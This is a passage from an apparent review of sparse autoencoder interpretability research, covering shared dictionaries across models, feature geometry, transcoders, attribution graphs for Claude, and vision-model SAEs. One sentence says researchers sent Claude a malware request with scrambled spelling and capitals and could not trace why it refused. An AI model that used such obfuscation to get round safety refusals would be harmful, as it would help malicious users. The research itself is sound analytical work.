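A month earlier, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) had published a two-stage shared interface in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They first trained adapters that translate the activations of four models into one 3,072-dimensional space, where vectors for the same text should be close together. They then trained an ordinary TopK SAE on vectors from all four. For the same text, any two of these models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, whereas random sets of features would almost never overlap. OLMo 2 7B, which was not used to train the SAE, shared just as many with each of the four.

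This result mainly shows that the adapters work. OLMo's adapter learned to match the average of the other models' vectors, and an SAE that receives nearly the same vector will activate nearly the same features, even if its weights are random. The result supports reusing one SAE across models, but it is weak evidence that the models had the same features before the adapters aligned them.

### Agreement caused by the text

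Two networks can have matching features because they process the same text, even if they have learned little in common. This risk is clearest for single-token features, because Heap and colleagues found them in untrained networks too.

Lan's team tested this by comparing a trained Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights were random, apart from the embeddings. Only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, and those had very low SVCCA and RSA scores. This suggests that the text alone does not explain the similarity between trained models. But the SAEs in this test were trained on only 100 million tokens. With SAEs trained this briefly, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed on average even when both networks were trained, so the difference is smaller than the main results suggest. Comparing two random networks would also help, by showing how much similarity the method finds when neither has learned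 anything.

Ognev and colleagues instead changed the text, training the dictionary on educational web pages and testing it on Wikipedia, where the median correlation between models was still 0.72. They conclude that the agreement comes from the models rather than from the shared training text. The test shows that the agreement isn't limited to the SAE's training text, but the four models probably saw much of the same web text, including Wikipedia, during their own training. Testing whether shared training data causes the agreement would require language models trained on clearly different text. Randomly initialised versions of the four models would be another useful control, to show how well a shared dictionary can do without learned features.

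### Agreement caused by filtering

Lan's team typically kept only 10% to 30% of feature pairs, so a high SVCCA score applies only to those selected pairs. For two Llama 3 models, they kept 7% of pairs, and the SVCCA score was still only 0.3.

The filters can raise the score a lot. For two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the increase was not just due to having fewer features. In one comparison between Pythia models, removing pairs with a shared partner raised the score from 0.03 to about 0.35.

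Random pairings control for chance but not for this selection. They show that the remaining features are paired meaningfully, but not what share of all features has a counterpart. The share of pairs that remain therefore matters as much as the similarity score. A low share doesn't prove that the models differ, though, since a poorly trained SAE also lowers it.

Researchers can also select which models to include. Before training their interface, Kim and colleagues checked whether a linear map could translate each candidate's activations into those of Llama 3.2 3B well enough to pick the matching text out of 4,096. They kept the models for which this worked more than half of the time. It worked at least 90% of the time for every model they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Their results therefore apply to models that were already easy to align, which the rejected models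 were not.

SharedSAE is less selective, because its main correlation covers 27,439 of its 32,768 features. In a more selective test, labels written separately from each model's examples agreed for 88 of 90 features, but most of the 90 came from features that all four models used and whose activations already correlated well.

### Agreement caused by joint training

SharedSAE's loss directly rewards agreement between models, so a high correlation partly reflects successful training. Selecting features separately for each model removes some of this effect and lowers the median correlation from 0.90 to 0.785, but each encoder has still been trained to select features that suit the other models.

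In an earlier version of the experiment, Ognev's team removed the loss term that required each model's features to reconstruct the other models. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Much of the agreement therefore did not depend on that term, although features were still selected jointly across the models.

Comparing the decoder directions provides a check that does not depend on how the models select features. SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.31 for the features that all four models used, compared with zero. This is real but fairly weak evidence that features are arranged similarly across the models.

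Adding a new model shows that features chosen without it can describe it well. This is not an independent check either, because the new model's encoder learns to use the features that the existing models select.

Inferring shared features from a shared dictionary also has a more basic problem. Suppose the activations of model B are an exact linear transformation of those of model A, so that x_B = Mx_A for some invertible matrix M. Any SAE for A can then be adapted to B by multiplying x_B by M⁻¹ before encoding and replacing each decoder direction d_i with Md_i. The feature activations are identical, whether or not the features are natural units of either model. A perfect shared dictionary would therefore show that the models contain the same information in linearly related forms, but not that they divide it into the same features.

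In real models, the best linear map that Ognev and colleagues found from one model's activations to another's explained 61% of the variance, while an early version of the shared dictionary explained about 73%. The dictionary therefore captures something that a linear map misses, but much of its success could still come from a linear relationship between the models.

Training a separate SAE on each model avoids pushing their features to match, but SAE features also vary between training runs, which hides features that the models may share. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different random starts had a median best correlation of only 0.77, so the 0.428 between different models probably understates what they have in common. Researchers could train the shared dictionary several times and match its features between runs. Ognev's team trained three versions from different random starts,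 and their explained variance differed by no more than 0.003, but this doesn't show that the three versions learned the same features.

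## How features are connected to one another

Bricken and colleagues reported that features connect into larger structures, but researchers use words such as "connected" and "related" for at least four different things. Consider a feature for Texas and a feature for Austin in the same language model:

- Their decoder directions may be similar.
- They may fire in the same documents (joint activation).
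- The Texas feature may help activate the Austin feature in a later layer, during a single pass through the network.
- The Texas feature may make the model write "Austin", and that word may activate the Austin feature on the next pass.

Only the last two kinds of connection are causal, and two features connected in one way need not be connected in another. For example, features for "the" in algebra and "the" in machine-learning text can have similar directions because they make similar next words more likely, even if they never fire on the same token.

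### Neighbourhoods of similar directions

Bricken and colleagues mapped the features in three of their dictionaries using UMAP, a method that projects high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. The base64 features formed one cluster and the Arabic features another, among many more. The clustering surprised the team, who had expected from toy models of superposition that feature directions would spread out roughly evenly to limit interference.

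Their preferred explanation is that neighbouring features have similar effects. For example, features that fire on full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter, so they would contribute similar patterns of neuron activity. Joint activation is another possible cause. The SAE may also create some of the similarity through absorption or hedging.

A UMAP plot is weak evidence of structure by itself, because UMAP distorts distances and can make unstructured data look clustered. A proper test must compare the original feature directions with a control. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure at three scales in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, and used such controls for the two larger scales.

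At the smallest scale, features may form parallelograms. If one direction turns male words into female ones, then "woman" minus "man" should roughly equal "queen" minus "king", so the four words form a parallelogram. A search for these shapes among SAE features found mostly noise. The model's own activations in an early layer helped explain why. The largest difference between words there was mainly their length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", and this difference distorts the parallelogram linking the two countries to their capitals.

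The team then applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups. Word pairs with the same relation, such as country and capital, now clustered tightly. But the analysis used the model's activations, so it does not show that SAE features form parallelograms. The method also takes the correct groups as input, and with few examples in 2,304 dimensions it can separate even random groups. Repeating the analysis with shuffled groups would show how much of the improvement comes from the method itself.

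### Features that fire in the same documents

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features fired within the same block of 256 tokens. From these counts they calculated the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

Comparing rare features requires a measure like phi, because two features that are nearly always off agree in most blocks whether or not they fire together. Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 10,000 blocks. If they fire together in 50 blocks, phi is about 0.49 and they agree in 99% of blocks. If they never fire together, phi is about −0.01, but they still agree in 98% of blocks.

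The team grouped about 16,000 features by phi, without using their directions. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

They then ran two tests that do not depend on any plot. In one, they regrouped the features by cosine similarity and measured how well the new groups matched the original ones. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled groups. In the other, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and its score was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

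These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. Random directions also lack any structure that SAE training creates by itself, so an SAE trained on a network with random weights would be a stricter control.

At the largest scale, the feature directions were spread unevenly through the space. The variance along successive principal components fell as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in the first layer and a late one. The hundredth component therefore has about 11% of the variance of the first in layer 12, and about 32% in the other two layers. The decline was steeper for SAE features than for the activations, so the structure of the activations does not fully account for it. Li's team did not explain why any of these structures form.

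Superposition accounts for overlap between feature directions, but it does not predict which features should be neighbours. In the essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel gives the example of the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the right order.

### Loops through generated text

In the one-layer model that Bricken's team studied, the features cannot influence one another during a single pass, because only the output comes after them. The larger structures that the team found all work through generated text. The team compares these structures to finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules.

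The simplest loop has one feature. The base64 feature makes the model more likely to output tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible base64 and so activate the feature again. If each new token had a 98% chance of activating the feature, the loop would last 50 tokens on average.

Two features form a loop that produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One fires on text in capitals and promotes an underscore, and the other fires on the underscore and promotes more capitals. Similar pairs occur in Tamil, where the tokenizer typically splits each character into two tokens. One feature fires on the first token and promotes the second, and the other fires on the second and promotes the first token of the next character.

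Four features together produce simple HTML, the code behind web pages:

| The feature fires on | It promotes | Example of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a tag, `<` | A tag name | `div` |
| A tag name | The end of the tag | `>` |
| The end of a tag | White space | A new line and tabs |
| White space | The start of a new tag | `<` |

Following this cycle gives text such as `<div>`, a new line and then `<span>`. The four features do not cover every case, because a tag name can also lead to "href", which begins a link address. These examples come from the dictionary of 512 features. In larger dictionaries, each feature splits and the system becomes more complicated. One larger dictionary had a chain of features that produced part of a standard phrase from software licences, which the model had apparently memorised.

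The features in these systems are linked through the text, whereas the features in a circuit carry out a computation together inside the network. The underscore feature fires in the same way whether a person or the model writes the underscore after "ARRAY". During training the model predicted text that people had written, so training did not favor features that work together through the model's own output. The loops exist because real variable names and web pages follow these patterns.

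Bricken and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could change this. A model trained that way learns from text it has generated, so its features could adapt to one another across tokens.

### Sparse feature circuits

In larger models, features in one layer can influence features in the next. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to find the features that cause a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

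Ablating every feature in turn would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from gradients. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, and raising it by 1 would increase the model's score for "are" relative to "is" by 0.5. Setting the activation to zero should then lower this relative score by about 1.5. The estimate is accurate only if the model's output changes roughly in proportion to the activation. The same calculation for pairs of features estimates how strongly one affects the other, and the circuit consists of the features and connections with large effects.

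Marks's team used such circuits to improve a classifier. A person looked through the features that affected its decisions and ablated those irrelevant to the task, after which the classifier generalised better. The team also built an automatic system that found thousands of circuits without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance.

### Replacing layers with transcoders

Connections between SAE features in different layers are hard to describe in general. They pass through the neurons of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. Each feature is a mixture of many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinear response, so the strength of a connection depends on the input.

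Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with a variant of the SAE. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, using only a few active features, so it can stand in for the neurons. If source feature s has activation a_s and decoder direction d_s, and a later feature t has encoder weights e_t, then the direct contribution of s to t is

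a_s (d_s · e_t)

If the source feature's activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.6, the source adds 1.2 to the target's score. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky's team found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability.

A feature may have a large dot product with another without influencing it in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found strong weights between features with no clear relation. If two features are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how much the features fire together, and many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But this correction can miss inhibition, because two features are seldom active together if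 one suppresses the other.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to map how a model arrives at one output token for one prompt. They call the result an attribution graph, and build it as follows:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** The team trains a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
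2. **Correct the replacement for the prompt.** They add the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly, but only on this prompt.
3. **List the nodes.** These are the input tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms and the likely output tokens.
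4. **Calculate the edges.** Each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, as in the formula above. The weight now also includes routes through the fixed attention patterns. Apart from a constant, the edges into a feature add up to its score before the activation threshold.
5. **Prune the graph.** The team removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
6. **Group similar features.** Researchers combine features that seem to play the same role into "supernodes", mostly by hand.
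7. **Intervene in the original model.** They suppress or raise a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

To prune, the team counts indirect influence as well as direct edges. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs to each node to add up to 1. Suppose an output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from token X, and the feature gets 0.6 of its input from token Y and 0.4 from an error term. Multiplying along each path gives token Y an influence of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on the output and the error term an influence of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

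If A is the table of all rescaled edges, adding up paths of every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Default pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%.

Anthropic released tools for building these graphs on open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other researchers have since adapted the method. *ADAG* (2026) traces connections between ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features and groups them automatically. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoder circuits to a model of cells.

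### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

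The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital, which also promote "Austin".

Lindsey's team labelled and grouped the features before testing the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

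In the most convincing test, the team replaced the intermediate step. They took the California features that were active when the prompt said "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the answer came only from a memorised link to Dallas. Some similar swaps needed stronger edits, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

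Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is uninformative because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some direct effects before that layer match the graph. The researchers therefore treat changes in the output as the best evidence.

A graph may predict what kind of change suppressing a feature will cause, but not the exact answer. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen's team found one path that calculates the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Likewise, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

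### What the graphs leave unexplained

The error terms make the corrected model match the original exactly, so the match doesn't show how much the features explain. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the team kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

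Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at input tokens, which is 0.72 in the small example above. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, that share is 100% for the output and 60% for the feature, which has an influence of 0.7, so the score is (1 + 0.7 × 0.6)/1.7, or about 0.84.

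In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. About 39% of the influence on the output therefore began at error terms, which nobody can interpret. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was only 0.37. Some prompts produce much worse graphs. When the researchers gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace why it refused.

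The scores do not cover attention, which the method takes as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the model found the right word to copy. The graphs also don't show how the model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. These explanations could matter for many features, because Liu and Deng found that SAE features influence the next layer's attention most in the middle of a model.

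Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Finally, the replacement model may compute the right activations in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in both models, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey's team reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The Dallas graph is therefore good evidence that Claude can reason in two steps internally, but it doesn't show how often Claude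 does so.

### Whether similar features have similar effects

In a one-layer model, features with nearly the same direction must have nearly the same output weights, because the path from the layer to the next-token scores is almost linear. In a deeper model, later layers can make the same edit to the activations have different effects in different contexts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much a single feature's effect varies. It did not compare pairs of similar features, but if one feature's effect changes with context, a shared label cannot guarantee that two features do the same thing.

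One study used three SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the researchers took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed the feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then checked whether these changes pointed in one direction, stayed within a few dimensions, or followed some other pattern.

The study compared "value-like" and "pointer-like" features. Value-like features help determine stored facts, in this case which country a city is in. Pointer-like features are active across many versions of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The table leaves out a few rare patterns and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task.

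| Effect of removing the feature | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No defined pattern | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total analysed | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

A feature can play the same role in every prompt but affect the output differently. For example, a feature that helps copy words should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Removing nine of the pointer-like features from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar random sets of features left it at 93.6% on average.

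The results for value-like features are harder to interpret. The selection method picked 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, so many probably have little to do with countries. The categories also depend on thresholds that the researchers set, and the study covers one layer of one model.

Attribution graphs give some evidence about how pairs of features relate within a single prompt. When Ameisen's team asked a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. All three had positive edges to the same later features, so they had similar effects in that prompt. But features with similar effects can fire on different prompts. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active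 on all of them.

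## Image and image-text models

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models, where tokens are natural units to count and label. Images have no such units, so researchers have had to measure the same properties in other ways. The results also depend on whether a model was trained on images alone or on images paired with text.

| Network | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1, supervised ViT | Photographs sorted into classes |
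| DINOv2, DINOv3 | Unlabelled images |
| CLIP, SigLIP | Images paired with captions |
| LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL | Images and text, with an image encoder joined to a language model |

### Patches and whole images

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and computes an activation vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. Many vision transformers also compute one vector for the whole image. An SAE trained on patch vectors shows where in the image each feature fires, while one trained on whole-image vectors can show that a picture contains a dog but not where the dog is.

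A map of the image patches that activate a feature can be misleading, because the network's layers pass information between patches. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected three image encoders to the language model Gemma 2 2B. They looked for features whose labels named an object in the picture, then checked whether the patch that activated each feature most strongly lay on that object. The patch was on the object in 93% of cases with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA (another encoder trained without text) and only 20% with CLIP. In one photograph, a CLIP patch far from the cat activated a "cat" feature.

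Labels are also harder to write. If a feature's strongest examples all show one breed of dog running on grass, the feature could stand for the breed, dogs in general, running or grass. Some researchers therefore measure how similar the images are, without naming what they have in common.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Interpretability researchers had studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron before SAEs became popular. Curve detectors are among its best-understood neurons, and each responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Together they do not cover every orientation, which left researchers puzzled about how the network represents the missing ones.

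In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and showed the network artificial curves in many orientations. Some SAE features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

The SAEs also separated some mixed neurons. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. It contributed most to three features, one for each kind of curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature's highest activation fell, while the highest activations of the other two rose.

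These results suggest that in a pure vision model, features can have clearer meanings than neurons. But they are only examples, and Gorton does not claim to have tested the pattern systematically.

### A monosemanticity score for images

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score that can cover every feature in a dictionary. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other:

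1. Run a large set of images through the network and record the feature's activation on each.
2. Rescale these activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image n a_n.
3. Use a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, to turn each image into a vector. The similarity s_nm of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors.
4. Average the similarities over all pairs of different images, giving each pair the weight a_n a_m.

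Written out, the score is

MS = Σ_{n≠m} a_n a_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} a_n a_m

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give tiny scores for any feature that seldom fires, so it cannot be how the team obtained the scores it reports.)

Pach et al. trained SAEs on whole-image vectors from CLIP. The table shows scores for CLIP's last layer, where the original neurons' average and maximum scores were both about 0.01.

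| Features per neuron | BatchTopK, average | BatchTopK, best | Matryoshka, average | Matryoshka, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Even when the dictionary had only one feature per neuron, about 90% of the Matryoshka features scored higher than the neurons. As the dictionary grew, the best score and the number of high-scoring features both rose, but the average score peaked at about four features per neuron and then fell. A best score of 1.00 is not very informative, because a feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would get it.

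Sparser SAEs also scored higher. In one comparison, as the number of active features per image increased from one to 50, the average score fell from 0.37 to 0.07 and explained variance rose from 31% to 75%.

The comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage because they are active to some degree on nearly every image, so almost all pairs of images get some weight. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on the 1% of images that show parrots and 0.5 on all others. Suppose also that two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8 and any other pair has 0.01. The parrot pairs get only 0.04% of the weight, so the neuron scores about 0.01. A feature that fires only on parrots scores 0.8, even though the strongest examples of both are all parrots.

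The results fit this explanation. Nearly all the neurons scored between 0.013 and 0.014, which is probably the average similarity of two random images. The score therefore depends on both whether a unit is sparse and whether its strongest examples have something in common.

The team's human study avoids this problem by showing people only the strongest examples. In each of 1,000 questions, people saw a set of 16 images for each of two units and chose the set whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed most. The score is therefore a good guide only to large differences between units.

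### Steering what a model sees

LLaVA passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Pach et al. put an SAE between CLIP and the language model and set one feature to the same value on every patch. They gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature, the poem mentioned more and more attributes of pencils, until it was only about pencils. Setting a "knife" feature to negative values removed mentions of knives, but not strawberries, from a description of a cutting board.

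The team also tested steering with 1,000 features that they had not selected for clear meanings. They asked the model for a one-word description of the white image and used CLIP similarity to measure how well the word matched the images that activated each feature most strongly. The average rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. Correct class names scored 0.283 and random ones 0.185, so steering moved the answers from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way up this range. The test did not measure what else changed in the answer.

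Kravets and colleagues report that Pach's team also found SAE directions better than difference in means for both adding and removing concepts. In language models, however, difference in means beat SAE features on AxBench.

#### Improving a classifier

CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of the possible class names. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make this more accurate by strengthening every SAE feature that was active on the image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.1% for one version of CLIP. The gains on two other datasets were between 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points.

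Replacing CLIP's vector with the SAE's reconstruction usually made classification worse, in one case lowering accuracy from 56.6% to 36.3%. Chatzoudis's team therefore kept the original vector and added only the change caused by strengthening the features.

It's unclear how much the features contribute. The team shows that, before a final adjustment of length, the steered vector is

x + α(x − b) + αε

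where x is the original vector, b is the SAE's constant offset, ε is the reconstruction error (x̂ − x) and α sets the strength. The offset is close to the average image vector. With a perfect SAE, ε would be zero and the edit would only move the image away from the average, which doesn't require any features. The natural control is to make that move without an SAE.

The team also chose which features to strengthen by comparing similar images of the same class with similar images of other classes. With correct labels for those images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 85.4%. The same comparison using ordinary CLIP vectors reached 84.1%, and on another dataset the CLIP vectors did better than the SAE (84.1% against 81.6%). Most of this gain seems to come from the labels rather than the features.

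Steering also failed on unfamiliar images. With an SAE trained on three datasets, it lowered accuracy on aircraft photographs from 24.9% to 18.6%. Steering only the images that the SAE reconstructed well prevented most of this loss.

#### Changing one object

Kravets's team wanted to edit one object without affecting the rest of the picture. Their method, VISTA, uses an SAE that was already available for the language model and had labels based on text. They trained a linear map from the image encoder to the language model, with an extra loss term:

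‖SAE(e) − e‖²

Here e is the activation vector of an image patch inside the language model. The term is small when the text SAE reconstructs e well. To edit an object, the team then subtracted the unwanted concept's direction, or added a new concept's direction, only on the patches that covered the object.

They tested this on 100 photographs. A language model scored each edited description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but added details not in the picture, and 2 if it worked cleanly. The table shows the average scores.

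| Method | Image encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same edits without the extra loss term | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| SAE on the image encoder, edits on all patches | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE on the image encoder, edits on the object | CLIP | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Another SAE trained on patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

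VISTA did much better with DINOv2 than the three earlier methods did with CLIP, but it did worse than all three when it also used CLIP, so part of its advantage comes from the encoder. This fits the finding that features on CLIP patches often describe something elsewhere in the picture, which makes it hard to edit one object by choosing its patches.

Even with the best version, nearly half of the removals introduced something that was not in the image. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting on it instead. Kravets and colleagues suggest that subtraction leaves a gap in the picture that the language model fills with something plausible.

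#### Image generators

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered the image generator Stable Diffusion by editing SAE features in its text encoder. This shows that text features can control the image, but it is weaker evidence about whether the part that generates the image has usable features of its own for visual concepts.

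### Splitting and hierarchy

The studies of dictionary size in CLIP are consistent with splitting but don't demonstrate it. Pach's team found more high-scoring features in larger dictionaries but didn't trace them back to broader features in smaller ones, the way Bricken and colleagues did for base64. The new features could be fragments of old ones or represent things the smaller dictionaries missed.

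There is better evidence that vision SAEs contain both general and specific features. Olson's team used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, to find the smallest category containing all the image classes that activate a feature. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. A feature that fires on four of five kinds of whale has a coverage of 0.8. If it also fires on one kind of car, the smallest shared category becomes very broad and the coverage falls almost to zero.

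SAEs trained on all 40 layers of DINOv2 had 491,520 features in total. Only 479 of these, about one in a thousand, matched a category closely enough to have a coverage above 0.99, partly because the measure is so strict. By comparison, 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units passed this threshold. One late layer alone had 90 features that exactly matched a category containing several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. A pure vision model can therefore have features for general categories without learning their names.

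Pach and colleagues tested whether a Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in the same order as a known hierarchy. They used photographs of living things and set the sizes of the SAE's five feature groups to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each feature, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most strongly and calculated the deepest taxonomic level that pairs of the species shared. A depth of 2 means that two species belong to the same phylum, and 4 means the same order.

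| Group of features | Number added | Average depth | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Second | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Third | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The SAE's order agrees with biology only loosely. Later groups tended to be more specific, but the three features in the first group, which would be kingdoms in a perfect match, were already more specific than a biological class. Grandien and colleagues also found that strong child features weaken their parents in image models, which is another reason not to treat these groups as a clean hierarchy.

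#### One curve or many detectors

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 raise the question of whether feature splitting is a property of the network or of the SAE. Curve orientation varies continuously, so an SAE has to cover it with features that each respond to a narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that both the neurons and Gorton's SAE features are parts of one continuous structure.

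To look for this structure, they replaced single features with blocks, which are small groups of directions that activate together. The method limits the number of active blocks but not how the activations vary within one. The size of a block's activation shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the concept it is, such as the orientation of a curve.

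A single block responded to curves in every orientation. Fel's team gave it 16 dimensions and analysed how its output changed as a curve turned through a full circle. The largest component, with 59% of the variance, repeated once per turn. A second (18%) repeated twice, so it was the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, and a third (12%) repeated three times. The second component could explain why some neurons respond equally to curves facing opposite ways. These neurons would be responding to one continuous variable rather than mixing two separate concepts.

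A large enough block can hold many separate features, so the fact that one block can describe the curves doesn't prove that the network treats them as one unit. The team therefore also compared the methods by description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits when their directions tend to be active together. For example, if each block has three directions, recording which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while recording the same 30 directions individually, out of 3,000, takes about 239.

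Larger blocks are not always better, because they also need more numbers to record the position inside them. In DINOv3, the shortest descriptions came from blocks with two to four dimensions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions still used only about three on average. This is evidence that many visual concepts have more than one dimension. If so, some of the narrow features in large dictionaries are pieces that the SAE created by splitting such concepts.

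### Making visual features recur

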